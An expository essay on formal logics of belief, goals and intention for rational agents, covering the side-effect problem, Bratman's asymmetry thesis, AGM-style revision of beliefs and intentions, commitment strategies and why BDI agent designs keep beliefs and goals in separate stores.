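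The realism constraint in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) requires every chosen world to be one that the agent believes possible. There must also be at least one chosen world. An agent with the goal p therefore believes that p is possible.

But the constraint has the odd consequence that an agent who believes p also has the goal p. The worlds the agent has chosen are all among those it believes possible, so whatever is true in every world it believes possible is also true in every world it has chosen. Someone who believes that the earth is round, for example, has the goal that it be round. In the GOAL language, by contrast, an agent that believes p cannot have p as a goal.

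One reply is that "goal" is the wrong word here. Creel and colleagues call the attitude "choice", and a person who chooses a course of events has to accept everything in it. Cohen and Levesque also define a narrower notion of achievement goal, in which an agent has p as a goal only if p comes true later in every chosen world and the agent believes p is false now. This definition excludes the roundness of the earth as a goal but not the sunrise, because at midnight the agent believes the sun is not up, and the sun comes up later in every world the agent believes possible.

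*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) changed each world into a tree with one past and a future that branches wherever the agent can choose between actions. If the agent is unsure of the facts, it has several trees. Something is optional if it happens on at least one branch, and inevitable if it happens on all of them. The agent forms goals by cutting off branches it does not want to pursue, and forms intentions by cutting off more.

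*Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives the example of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. He believes that he can stand for the House again, stand for the Senate or retire. He is unsure what an opinion poll would show and whether he would win a Senate race, so he has four belief trees, one for each combination of poll result and race result. Phil believes that he could retire but does not seriously consider it, so his goal trees have no branch on which he retires.

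Cutting branches cannot stop the sunrise from being a goal, because the sun rises on every branch of every tree the agent believes possible. Rao and Georgeff therefore use a different condition for this case, which they call strong realism. For every tree the agent believes possible, there must be a goal tree that is either the same tree or what remains after some of its branches are cut. This ensures that the agent believes it has some way of achieving its goals. But the agent may also have goal trees that are not part of any tree it believes possible. If the sun does not rise in one of these, the sunrise is not a goal, however firmly the agent believes the sun will rise.

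If an agent is sure the sun will rise, it is hard to see in what sense it has chosen a world without a sunrise. The additional trees make more sense as a way of recording that the sunrise is not part of the agent's goal. They do record this, but the theory does not explain which additional trees a particular agent should have.

In both theories, an agent that has p and q as goals also has p ∧ q as a goal, just as with beliefs, because if p and q are each true in every chosen world, so is p ∧ q. Rao and Georgeff accept this because they count only consistent, chosen desires as goals. The difference between their theory and the GOAL language over conflicting goals is therefore partly about what "goal" means. All of these accounts allow an agent to want incompatible things, but Rao and Georgeff call them goals only after the agent has chosen between them.

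### The patient at the dentist

The side-effect problem is to find a logic in which an agent need not intend everything it believes its intended actions will cause. For example, a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that a filling always hurts. She expects the pain but does not intend it. Rao and Georgeff credit a version of this example to earlier work by Cohen and Levesque.

Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Creel and colleagues describe three things agents do with their intentions: they look for ways to carry them out, avoid adopting intentions that would get in the way, and keep trying after a failure. The patient does none of this with the pain. If the filling turned out not to hurt, she would not ask the dentist to try again. Her belief about the pain still affects what she does, and Rao and Georgeff note that it may lead her to bring a strong painkiller. This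 would make no sense if she intended the pain.

Under Cohen and Levesque's realism constraint, however, pain is one of her goals. With f for "she has the filling" and p for "she is in pain", the reasoning has three steps:

1. She believes f → p, so by realism f → p is true in every chosen world.
2. Her goal is f, so f is true in every chosen world.
3. So p is true in every chosen world, and p is a goal.

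Cohen and Levesque try to avoid this result by requiring an intention to be a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. Suppose the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic, and the patient stops being sure that the filling will hurt. She can drop the goal of pain, even though she is not yet in pain and still thinks she might be, so the pain was never a persistent goal. But as Rao and Georgeff object, this works only if her belief wavers at some point. If she goes on believing the filling will hurt until it does, the pain counts as a persistent goal.

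In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the patient can have one goal tree in which the filling hurts and another in which it does not. The filling is a goal because it takes place in both trees, but the pain is not a goal because it occurs in only one. The logic allows a patient to want the filling without wanting the pain but does not require this, so it can also represent a patient who wants the pain too. A third set of trees represents her intentions in the same way.

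The result depends on the additional goal trees. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* adds the reverse condition, that every goal tree must be part of some tree that the agent believes possible. In every tree the patient believes possible, each branch with a filling also has pain on it, and removing branches cannot produce one with a filling and no pain. The reverse condition therefore makes the pain a goal again. Rao and Georgeff call these conditions very strong and say that relaxing them solves some of the known problems.

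| Logic | How beliefs limit goals | Is the pain automatically a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| GOAL language | The agent has no goal that it already believes achieved | No |
| Cohen and Levesque, any goal | Every chosen world is one the agent believes possible | Yes |
| Cohen and Levesque, persistent goal | As above, and the agent keeps the goal until it seems achieved or impossible | Only if her belief never wavers |
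| Rao and Georgeff, strong realism | Every tree the agent believes possible contains a goal tree | No |
| Rao and Georgeff, with the reverse condition | Every goal tree is also part of a tree the agent believes possible | Yes |

The GOAL language avoids the problem in the simplest way. Having a goal commits an agent only to that goal's logical consequences. The patient believes that if she has the filling, she will be in pain, but this is not a logical truth, so she can have the filling as a goal without having the pain as one.

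This may exclude too much. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) think that if an agent wants to go to Madrid and believes that Madrid is in Spain, a logic may derive the goal of going to Spain. But the inference about the filling has the same form, so a designer who allowed such inferences for every belief would give the patient the goal of pain. The cases seem different, since going to Madrid is a way of going to Spain, while the pain is a separate event that the filling causes. To treat them differently, a logic would need to distinguish these two kinds of belief, and none of the logics in the table does.

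### Intending without believing

According to Bratman's asymmetry thesis, it is irrational for a person to intend to do something while believing that she will not do it, but it is not irrational for her to intend to do it without believing that she will.

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) illustrates how someone can rationally intend to do something without believing that he will do it. His example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home. The cyclist knows that he is absent-minded and tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bike, so he is doubtful that he will stop, although he does not believe that he will ride past either.

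Bratman requires a person's intentions to be jointly consistent with her beliefs, other things being equal. People settle on plans in advance to coordinate what they do over time and with others, and a plan can do this only if the person could carry out all of it if her beliefs were true. Desires do not have to meet this requirement. Someone can want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing that there is no time for both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

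Some philosophers, including Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman, have held that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. One piece of evidence is that "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go" sounds odd. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, go further and identify an intention with a belief based on practical reasoning. Bratman argues against the belief requirement using cases like the bookstore, where a person plainly has a plan but doubts he will carry it out.

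Bratman argues that rationally intending an action requires more than believing one is more likely than not to succeed, because such beliefs do not combine in the way intentions should. Suppose a person thinks she has a 0.6 chance of doing one thing and an independent 0.6 chance of doing another. Her chance of doing both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If this belief were the only requirement, she could rationally intend each action but not both together, which would make her intentions useless as parts of one plan.

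A goal can guide what a person does without being an intention in this sense. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows he cannot hit both, because the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. But each target is hard to hit, and trying for both gives him the best chance of hitting one. This strategy is sensible even though he knows he cannot achieve both goals. Bratman concludes that the player does not intend to hit either target, and perhaps intends only to try to hit each.

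Cohen and Levesque's realism constraint fits both halves of the thesis. An agent cannot choose p while believing that p is false, because p would have to be both true and false in every chosen world. But it can choose p without believing p, because p may be false in some of the worlds it did not choose. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) say that their branching-time logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis. A likely reason is that their trees show what can happen without marking one branch as what will happen. The logic can rule out intending something one believes impossible, but it cannot describe a cyclist who believes that he could stop at the bookstore but that he will not.

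Núñez (2019), in *Requirements of intention in light of belief*, argues that even the first half of the thesis is not a strict requirement, because people can believe something without being certain of it. He believes that his blood type is O-positive because several doctors have told him so. If a student asks him his blood type for a survey, he can answer "O-positive" rather than pay $10 for a test. But if a paramedic asks before a transfusion, he should take the test, even though his belief hasn't changed, because it would be foolish to rely on a belief that might be wrong when so much is at stake. Intentions that ignore such a belief need not be irrational. For example, a rescuer may believe that a trapped miner is dead, without being certain, and still intend to bring him out alive.

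Bratman could reply that the rescuer intends only to try, like the player of the video games. He also says that his requirement holds "other things equal", so he can allow some exceptions. Núñez argues against a requirement that nobody could break without being irrational, and he acknowledges that some people understand requirements of rationality less strictly.

The gap between belief and certainty is also a problem for the rules about belief. If believing something meant having a credence above 0.9, a person with a credence of 0.91 in each of two unrelated sentences would believe each one. But her credence in their conjunction would be about 0.83, so she would not believe that both are true. Beliefs would then not always combine, just as goals don't in the GOAL language. Logics in which beliefs always combine treat the agent as certain of everything it believes. They also assume that the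 agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, which no person does.

### Wishful thinking

In wishful thinking, a goal causes a belief. A student who badly wants to have passed an exam may come to believe that she has, without any evidence. The GOAL axioms do not exclude this, because her beliefs may be consistent, and passing is no longer a goal once she believes she has passed. She may then have the same beliefs and goals as a student who has seen her result. Her mistake is in how she arrived at the belief, so a rule about which beliefs and goals may occur together cannot exclude it.

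An agent can also make this error in planning, by acting as if the facts suited its goals. Rule-based logics can prevent this because they record which rule supports each conclusion. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, Alice has a rule for Saturdays that lists three outcomes in order of preference: visit John, visit her parents, or watch a movie at home. A second rule, about her beliefs, is that she does not visit John if he is away. When John is away on a Saturday, the first rule supports visiting him and the second opposes it, so if the first rule took priority, Alice would go to John's house even though he wasn't there.

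Governatori and colleagues therefore let beliefs override any conflicting intention. Visiting John is still Alice's "goal", their term for her most preferred outcome, but her intention is the next outcome on the list, visiting her parents. They report that beliefs also always override conflicting intentions in an earlier design, BOID (for belief, obligation, intention and desire). The designer can still decide how obligations rank against desires there, which makes the agent more social or more selfish.

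An agent of this kind may intend something that it already believes. Suppose John is ill, and Alice would prefer to stay away or, failing that, to keep the visit short. If she believes she is going to visit him anyway, the logic implies that she intends both to visit and to keep the visit short. Governatori and colleagues point out that an intention that matches her beliefs is sure to succeed. In the GOAL language, the visit could not be one of her goals, because she would have nothing left to achieve.

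Giving beliefs priority works well when the agent's decision cannot affect what the belief is about. Nothing Alice intends, for example, will bring John home. But someone on a diet may believe that he will eat the cake tonight, and if this belief overrides his intention not to eat it, he is more likely to give in. The asymmetry thesis only rules out having both the belief and the intention, so he could also resolve the conflict by giving up the belief. This would be wishful thinking if his resolutions never affected what he ate, but if they usually did, his intention would be evidence that he will not eat the cake.

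## How beliefs and goals are revised

An agent may learn something that makes its beliefs and intentions no longer fit together. If an airline cancels a flight, for example, a passenger has to work out which beliefs and goals to give up. Logicians' standard theory of belief revision is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985 and which is named after their initials. Theories of how goals and intentions change came later and borrow a good deal from it.

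### Revising beliefs in the AGM theory

In the AGM theory, an agent's beliefs form a set K that includes all its logical consequences. K*A stands for the agent's beliefs after it revises K to take in new information A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates* lists eight conditions on this operation. The agent must accept A. If A does not contradict K, the agent adds A with its consequences and gives up nothing. If A contradicts K but is not itself a contradiction, the agent must give up enough old beliefs to be consistent again. The theory assumes that the agent has already checked whether A deserves to be believed.

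Suppose the visitor to Professor Smith's office believes that the door is shut, and that if the door is shut, Smith is away. He therefore believes that Smith is away. Then he hears Smith talking inside. He now has to believe that Smith is in, and he cannot keep both premises, because together they imply that Smith is away. The eight conditions allow him to give up either premise.

The choice depends on which possibilities he finds more plausible. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved in 1991 that an agent satisfies the AGM conditions exactly when it revises its beliefs as if it had a ranking of models, with the models of its present beliefs at the top. When it learns A, it discards the models in which A is false and believes whatever is true in all the highest-ranked models that remain. The visitor's ranking might be:

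| Office door | Professor Smith | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | Away | First (what he believes now) |
| Open | In | Second |
| Open | Away | Third |
| Shut | In | Fourth |

Hearing Smith eliminates the two models in which he is away. Of the remaining two, the visitor finds the one with the open door more plausible, so he now believes that the door is open and keeps his if-then belief. If the visitor had ranked the bottom row second, he would have kept the belief that the door is shut and given up the if-then belief. If he had ranked the two rows equally, he would have no opinion about whether the door is open or whether the if-then belief is true.

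In AGM, how much an agent keeps when it revises its beliefs depends mostly on how it ranks the models outside those beliefs, and the theory does not supply this ranking. The conditions allow an agent to rank all these models equally. Any news that contradicted its beliefs would then leave it believing only the news and its consequences. AGM therefore does not guarantee that an agent gives up as little as possible, though people often describe it that way.

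### What the same news does to a goal

When Anscombe's detective and shopper see margarine in the basket instead of butter, the detective gives up his belief but the shopper keeps his goal. Smith used this persistence to define desire. If a designer had stored the shopper's goal in K, the set of his beliefs, the AGM conditions would require him to remove it, because it contradicts the new information, which he must accept.

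If they see butter instead, the detective keeps his belief, and the shopper can drop his goal because he has achieved it. In Jeffrey's decision theory, too, someone who is certain that something is true no longer desires it. So evidence against a sentence removes the belief but leaves the goal, while evidence for it supports the belief and ends the goal, at least if it is an achievement goal.

Nigam and Leite, in *Using Dynamic Logic Programming to Obtain Agents with Declarative Goals*, build this difference into an agent whose goals are a series of logic programs, in which later rules override earlier ones. When the agent believes that p is true, it adds a rule that p is not a goal unless p is marked for maintenance. A maintenance goal therefore returns whenever p becomes false again, while an achievement goal stays dropped unless the agent adopts it again. If the shopper followed this rule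 and his goal was only to get butter into his basket, he would not go back for it if it fell out on the way to the till. He would need the goal of bringing butter home, or of keeping it in the basket until he had paid.

### What removes a goal

Leask's doctoral thesis *GROVE*, on how agents should revise their intentions, describes an imaginary Mars rover that collects rocks and puts them in a bin. If its wheels slip and a rock falls into the bin by accident, the rover should drop the goal of depositing that rock, because it has already achieved it. It should also drop the goal of collecting a rock that turns out to be the tip of an enormous boulder, because collecting it is impossible.

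A failed plan does not always make the goal impossible. When another rock falls beside the bin, the rover can pick it up and try again. An obstacle may also be temporary. In Nigam and Leite's example, an agent has the goal of writing a conference paper unless the deadline has passed. If the organisers postpone the deadline, a new rule restores the goal.

An agent can also lose its reason for a goal. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) describes a man in Paris who plans to take a taxi to Orly airport, eat there, and fly to London to visit a colleague. She calls to say she is no longer in London. He could still make the trip, but he drops the desire to go, the intention to fly and the intention to eat at the airport. He is still hungry, so he decides to eat at home.

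Finally, a goal may be dropped because it conflicts with a stronger one. If the rover's trailer has room for only one more rock and the rover notices a better one, it may abandon a rock that it has already driven towards. It has learned nothing that makes the first rock less worth having, but it prefers the new one and cannot carry both.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff defined three commitment strategies, which differ in how many of these grounds for dropping a goal an agent recognises. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe them as follows:

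- A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also drops a goal that it believes impossible.
- An open-minded agent also drops a goal when its motivation for the goal no longer holds.

Suppose the man in Paris wants to be in London this evening. The table shows what he does with this goal under each strategy after each of four pieces of news.

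| What he learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| His flight is off, but he can still catch a train | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| He has no way of reaching London tonight | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| His colleague has left London | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| He has arrived in London | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |

In the second row, the blindly committed traveller keeps looking for transport he believes does not exist. In the third, the single-minded traveller flies to London even though he has nobody to see there. The open-minded traveller does best in all four cases, but he has to keep checking whether he still has reason to pursue his goals. Bratman argued that intentions are useful because they save an agent with limited time from reopening every question, so constant checking would defeat their purpose.

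How often an agent should reconsider its intentions seems to depend on its environment. Leask reports simulations by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in which agents that abandoned impossible intentions at once usually did better than blindly committed ones. The most effective agents reconsidered only in response to certain changes in the environment. In later experiments, Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge found that reconsidering helps more when the environment changes faster.

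### A database of beliefs and a database of intentions

Commitment strategies deal with one goal at a time, but changing one plan can disrupt others. In 2009 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating this as a problem of database management. A planner sends observations to a belief database and intended actions to an intention database, which lists when the agent will carry out each action. Each database must be consistent, both internally and with the other. According to *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (van Zee and Doder, 2016), Shoham developed these ideas further in Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015.

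Van Zee and Doder list Shoham's three requirements:

1. If one intended action immediately follows another, the results of the earlier one must not conflict with what the later one needs.
2. An agent that intends an action does not believe that the action's preconditions are false.
3. An agent that intends an action believes that its results will come about.

An agent can therefore plan to buy food without believing it has enough money, as long as it does not believe it has too little. The third requirement is stricter than Bratman's view of intention. His absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore but doubts that he will, so he would not meet it.

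Beliefs about the results of its own plans can lead an agent to adopt and drop the same plan repeatedly. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, recall an example by Drew McDermott in which Dudley sees that a train is about to hit Nell and plans to rescue her. Once he has the plan, he believes the train will not hit her, so he drops the plan as unnecessary. He then believes again that the train will hit her, and starts planning again. To prevent this, van Zee and colleagues separate strong beliefs, which do not depend on the agent's intentions, from weak beliefs, which follow from its strong beliefs and intentions together. Dudley plans using only his strong beliefs, which still include the danger to Nell, so he keeps the plan.

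When news arrives, the agent first revises its strong beliefs by the AGM conditions and takes no account of its intentions, which keeps out wishful thinking. It then revises its intentions to fit the new beliefs. A set of intentions is coherent if the agent's strong beliefs leave open that it could carry out all of them together. Van Zee and colleagues give five postulates for adding a new intention:

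- The resulting intentions are coherent with the agent's beliefs.
- The agent adopts the new intention if that intention is coherent on its own, even if every old one has to go.
- If the new intention is coherent with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all.
- The agent adopts nothing except the new intention.
- The agent drops no old intention that it could have kept.

These postulates can have alarming results. In one example, a household robot intends to buy food at time 0 and then receives the intention to buy cleaning equipment at time 2. It has money for only one, but it could rob a bank at time 1. Because the robbery would let it buy both, the two intentions are coherent, so the robot must adopt the new one, and it now weakly believes that it will rob the bank. Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving it the strong belief that it will never rob a bank. This turns a constraint into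 a belief, which new evidence could overturn. If the robot later came to think a robbery possible, the AGM conditions would remove the only thing that ruled it out. Van Zee and colleagues note that the protection can change with the robot's beliefs, and that it is safer to leave robbery out of its available actions.

### The dentist, the meal and the film

In another of their examples, an agent can go to the dentist or stay at work at time 0, and can eat out or see a film at time 1. It intends to go to the dentist and then eat out. It now learns that it cannot eat after seeing the dentist, and it receives a new intention to see the film at time 1.

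If the agent takes in both items together, it adopts the film and drops the meal, which is at the same time. The last postulate requires it to keep the dentist appointment, because it can still go there before the film.

Suppose instead that the agent first learns only the news about eating. It can still see the dentist or eat out, but not both, and the postulates allow it to keep either intention. If it keeps the meal, it drops the dentist. When it then receives the intention to see the film, it drops the meal too, leaving only the film. It could now fit in the dentist again, but it no longer has that intention, and the postulates do not let it adopt any new intention except the film.

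The two procedures give different results only if the agent keeps the meal, rather than the dentist, in the first step. Beliefs behave similarly in the AGM theory, where revising by "A and B" gives the same result as revising by A and then adding B, provided that B does not contradict what the agent believes after learning A.

Van Zee and colleagues also describe a rule for choosing, in which the agent adopts the new intention first and then keeps each old one that still fits, checking them in order of time. With this rule, it would keep the dentist appointment. But if the new intention had been to stay at work at time 0, the agent would have dropped the meal in the first step and the dentist appointment in the second. If it had handled both items together, it could have worked and then eaten out. An agent could avoid such losses by remembering the plans it has dropped, or by waiting to see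 what else comes up before choosing.

Their representation theorem extends the result about rankings of models to agents with intentions. An agent satisfies all the postulates exactly when it revises as if it used a plausibility ranking of models for its beliefs and a selection function for its intentions. Its new beliefs are whatever is true in the most plausible models in which the new information is true. The selection function takes these beliefs and the new intention and returns the intentions to keep. The ranking cannot distinguish models that differ only in what the agent actually does, so the agent's intentions cannot influence its strong beliefs.

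The theorem explains more about beliefs than about intentions. For beliefs, it replaces the AGM conditions with a ranking, which is quite different from them. But the five conditions on the selection function for intentions restate the five postulates almost word for word, and they do not explain why an agent should prefer the dentist to the meal.

### Choosing what to keep by its value

Grant and colleagues add values and costs to the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. The benefit of a set of intentions is the value of what they would achieve minus the cost of the actions. The man in Paris puts a value of 1,100 on being in London, no longer hungry, after a good meal. Without the good meal, the value is 1,035. His two main options are:

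- taxi, meal at the airport, flight: 1,100 − 590 = 510
- bus, takeaway food, flight: 1,035 − 540 = 495

He therefore chooses the taxi. If the fare rose by 20, the benefit of taking the taxi would fall to 490 and he would take the bus instead. Unlike the call from his colleague, the higher fare would not change his desires.

Grant and colleagues call an agent rational if it meets five conditions. Its beliefs are consistent, it believes it can carry out each of its intended actions, its goals are consistent with one another, it believes it has not yet achieved any of them, and no other set of intentions that meets the other four conditions has a higher benefit. After any change, the agent has to meet all five again. If several sets of intentions tie for the highest benefit, it chooses the one closest to its old intentions, because small changes take less effort and leave it with plans it already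 knows.

Under Grant and colleagues' conditions, an agent favors its old intentions only when the alternatives are equally beneficial, so it would change its plans for the slightest gain in benefit. Its intentions would have little of the stability that Bratman wanted, unless the costs include the trouble of changing plans. Van Zee and colleagues, by contrast, forbid an agent to drop an old intention that it could have kept.

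Leask objects that Grant and colleagues leave out time. In their model, each intended action is a single unit, so the agent cannot be halfway through an intention, and carrying out one intention never affects whether the agent can carry out another. Leask's own model, also called GROVE, expands each goal into every complete sequence of actions that would achieve it. It then interleaves the sequences for different goals, discards the combinations the agent could not carry out given its beliefs, and selects the one the agent most prefers. If circumstances change, the agent looks for the best way to continue from where it is.

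Leask illustrates this with a cafeteria agent that has orders for a coffee and a tea and has just picked up a cup. If the customer cancels the coffee, the agent should use the cup for the tea instead of putting it down and starting again. If the agent has already poured the coffee, it can't use the cup for the tea and has to discard some of its progress.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Two sequences of five actions can be interleaved in 252 ways, and three in 756,756, even before the agent considers alternative plans for each goal. Leask therefore also gives a version that examines only a sample of the combinations, which may miss the best one.

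### Obligations that outlast the evidence

An agent can drop an intention, but usually not an obligation. In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) study how obligations begin and end, using a logic of change in which each situation is the result of a sequence of actions. In their example, an agent who unlocks a door acquires an obligation to get it locked again. Locking it ends that obligation and creates a new one to notify the manager, which lasts until the agent does so, even if the agent moves to another place in the meantime.

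Kalala and colleagues contrast actions that create obligations with actions that produce knowledge. An agent who checks a door may learn either that it is locked or that it is unlocked, whereas unlocking it creates only an obligation to lock it. If she checks and finds the door unlocked, her belief changes but her obligation stays.

This resembles blind commitment, except that the obligation ends when the door is actually locked, not when the agent believes it is. If she wrongly believes she has locked it, she will drop the goal of locking it but still have the obligation.

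In this account, an obligation ends only when an action makes the required sentence true. This works for one-off duties, but a duty to keep the door locked all night would end as soon as she locked it. The account also has no way for the manager to release her. Nigam and Leite allow this with a rule that removes an obligation from an agent's goals when an agreement ends.

### Whether evidence changes goals

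Evidence can change goals as well as beliefs. The man in Paris gives up his trip because of a phone call, and the rover gives up the boulder because of what it sees. It is more plausible that beliefs and goals differ in how they respond to one kind of evidence. Learning that p is false is a reason to give up the belief that p, but it is not in itself a reason to give up the goal that p.

Most of the exceptions involve instrumental goals, which an agent has only because it believes they will help it achieve something else. Sardina and Padgham describe an agent who wants to quench her thirst, so she sets out to buy a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water. She should drop the goal of buying soda, adopt the goal of buying water, and keep the goal of quenching her thirst. Some agent programming languages allow her to give up on quenching her thirst, and others allow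 her to wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. To avoid both mistakes, the agent needs a record of which goals are meant to achieve which others.

Hume accepted changes of this kind, writing in the *Treatise* that our passions yield to reason as soon as we see that they rest on a false supposition or on means that will not work. A defender of the slogan can therefore restrict it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Grant and colleagues' traveller shows how easily we can mistake an instrumental goal for a final one. In their model, being in London is a basic desire with a value of 1,000, and nothing connects that value to the colleague. But the traveller's reaction to her call suggests that he wanted to be in London only to see her.

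Some cases are harder to explain this way. Suppose a student wants to be a surgeon for its own sake, not for the money or to please anyone. After a year in a hospital, she finds the work dull and no longer wants it. The year seems to have given her evidence that changed a final goal. A defender of the slogan could reply that she really wanted absorbing work, and that surgery was a means to it. Or perhaps the year changed her desires without giving her a reason to change them, as a heavy lunch removes a desire for cake.

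The reply about absorbing work may be right, but a defender of the slogan could invent a deeper goal to explain any change of mind. If the change is the only evidence that the student had the deeper goal, no case could count against the slogan. The reply is more convincing if there is other evidence for that goal, for example if she had also considered becoming a pilot for the same reason.

The designer of an artificial agent can decide whether evidence changes its final goals. Nigam and Leite's agents have rules that rewrite their goals when they come to believe something. In one example, an agent adopts the maintenance goal of being married once it marries. After a divorce, another rule removes that goal, and the agent does not want to marry again. Neither change has to serve another goal. The agent does not try to make the rules themselves true, as it would if they were its deepest goals.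 For instance, the rule about divorce gives it no reason to seek or avoid a divorce.

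## Why agent designs store goals and beliefs separately

An agent that revises its beliefs and goals by different rules must be able to tell which of its sentences are beliefs and which are goals. Most designers give it a separate store for each. A single store with a label on every sentence, like the label on the fox's rule about hunger, would also work as long as every part of the program handled each sentence according to its label.

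### The fox and the crow, cycle by cycle

In *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More*, an agent repeatedly observes the world, thinks, decides what to do and acts. It uses logic to think. Each observation gives it new sentences to reason with, and each action changes the world it observes next.

The fox starts with her maintenance goal of having food and eating it whenever she becomes hungry, and with a few beliefs:

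- An animal has an object if it is near the object and picks it up.
- The fox is near the cheese if the crow has the cheese and sings.
- The crow sings if the fox praises it.
- Cheese is a kind of food, and food is a kind of object.

She has time for only one step of reasoning in each cycle.

| Cycle | Added to her beliefs | Achievement goals after thinking | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is hungry | Have food, eat it | None |
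| 2 | Nothing | Be near food, pick it up, eat it | None |
| 3 | The crow has cheese, so she is near the cheese if the crow sings | As before | None |
| 4 | Nothing | The crow sings, pick up the cheese, eat it | None |
| 5 | Nothing | Praise the crow, pick up the cheese, eat it | Praises the crow |
| 6 | She praised the crow | Pick up the cheese, eat it | Tries to pick it up |
| 7 | She did not pick it up | As before | Tries again |
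| 8 | She picked it up | Eat the cheese | Eats it |
| 9 | She ate it | None | None |

In cycle 1 the fox reasons forward from her hunger and the maintenance goal to an achievement goal. In cycles 2, 4 and 5 she reasons backward. She finds a belief whose conclusion would achieve a goal and replaces the goal with that belief's conditions, until she reaches something she can do directly. She can use the same belief in both directions. In cycle 3 she reasons forward from seeing the crow to a new belief about when she is near the cheese, and in cycle 4 she reasons backward from that belief to the goal that the crow sings.

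Observations add to the fox's beliefs, and using a belief does not remove it, so after the meal she still knows how to make a crow sing. Her achievement goals disappear as she replaces or achieves them, and after cycle 9 only the maintenance goal is left.

Kowalski acknowledges a gap in this cycle. The fox checks whether each action succeeds, but not whether the action achieves its goal. In cycle 6 she observes that she has praised the crow and crosses that action off, without checking that the crow sang. If this crow doesn't respond to praise, she will keep trying to pick up cheese that is still in the crow's beak.

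### The BDI interpreter

The fox has only one meal to think about. An agent with several goals has to choose between them, and a BDI agent keeps the result of that choice in a third store, for its intentions. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff give the main loop of such an agent. In each round, it:

1. reads a queue of recent events and generates options,
2. selects some of the options and adds them to its intentions,
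3. performs an action if an intention calls for one now,
4. adds new outside events to the queue,
5. drops the desires and intentions that it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the same process starting from perception. A belief revision function combines what the agent perceives with its existing beliefs and keeps out contradictions. The agent then generates desires and filters them into intentions.

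| Store | What changes it | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Perception, after belief revision | Generating options and judging which are achievable |
| Desires | New options, and the removal of achieved or impossible ones | Supplying candidates for intentions |
| Intentions | Filtering, and the removal of achieved or impossible ones | Choosing the next action and generating further options |

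The fox's step from hunger to wanting food corresponds to generating an option. Her backward reasoning has no exact counterpart, because most BDI agents look up a ready-made plan instead of working one out. Rao and Georgeff treat these plans as special beliefs about how to achieve things. Apart from plans, their practical system stores only simple facts about the present, with no "or" or "if". A general theorem prover could take any length of time to reach a conclusion, so it would be useless to an agent that has to react quickly.

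Rao and Georgeff's main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system that was on trial at Sydney airport. It had an agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind and ordering the landings. They argue that such a system needs stored beliefs because it gets wind readings only from some aircraft at some times, so it has to store earlier ones. It also needs stored intentions for the reason Bratman gave, since it has no time to recalculate the landing order after every change in the wind.

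Their case for storing desires is weaker. They accept that a system could compute its objectives when needed instead of storing them, and that a program can behave like a BDI agent without a separate data structure for each attitude. They chose separate structures because these help the program communicate with people and should make it easier to build, maintain and verify.

### What separate stores prevent

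One body of beliefs can serve many goals. Suppose the fox had no separate beliefs, only the rule "if I am hungry and a crow has cheese, praise the crow". If she wanted cheese for her cubs when she was not hungry herself, this rule would not apply, and she would need a second rule that relied on the same fact, that crows sing when praised. If crows then stopped singing when praised, she would have to correct both rules, and if she missed one she would keep acting on it. If she stored her beliefs separately from her goals, she would have to correct only the belief that crows sing when praised.

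An agent with separate stores can also change its goals without relearning how the world works. OASIS's information about wind and aircraft is useful whether the airport's goal is to save fuel or to land as many planes as possible. If OASIS had only a table of which instruction to give in each situation, a new objective could make much of the table wrong, even though the planes flew as before.

Rao and Georgeff report that when developers of another system, which simulated air combat, replaced rules written in Fortran with BDI plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. This was not a controlled experiment, and the new language was also easier to write in, so the figure does not show how much of the time saved came from separating goals from beliefs.

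An agent's beliefs can also change while its goals stay the same. In one example from *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents*, a software agent at a railway station refuses a request for a train's arrival time because it doesn't know the answer. After a central office supplies the time, the agent receives the same request again and answers it using the rules it already had.

Separate stores also let an agent check its success against the world. Kowalski's fox could have noticed that the crow was silent if she had compared what she observed with what her praise was meant to achieve. KGP agents can make this comparison because they have rules about the effects of actions and can plan sensing actions to look for those effects. They can also check an action's preconditions. Before buying a plane ticket to Denver online, a businessman's KGP agent checks that it has a connection and that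 the airline sells those tickets online. A program whose only record of the goal was "click the buy button" would record success after the click, even if the businessman had no ticket.

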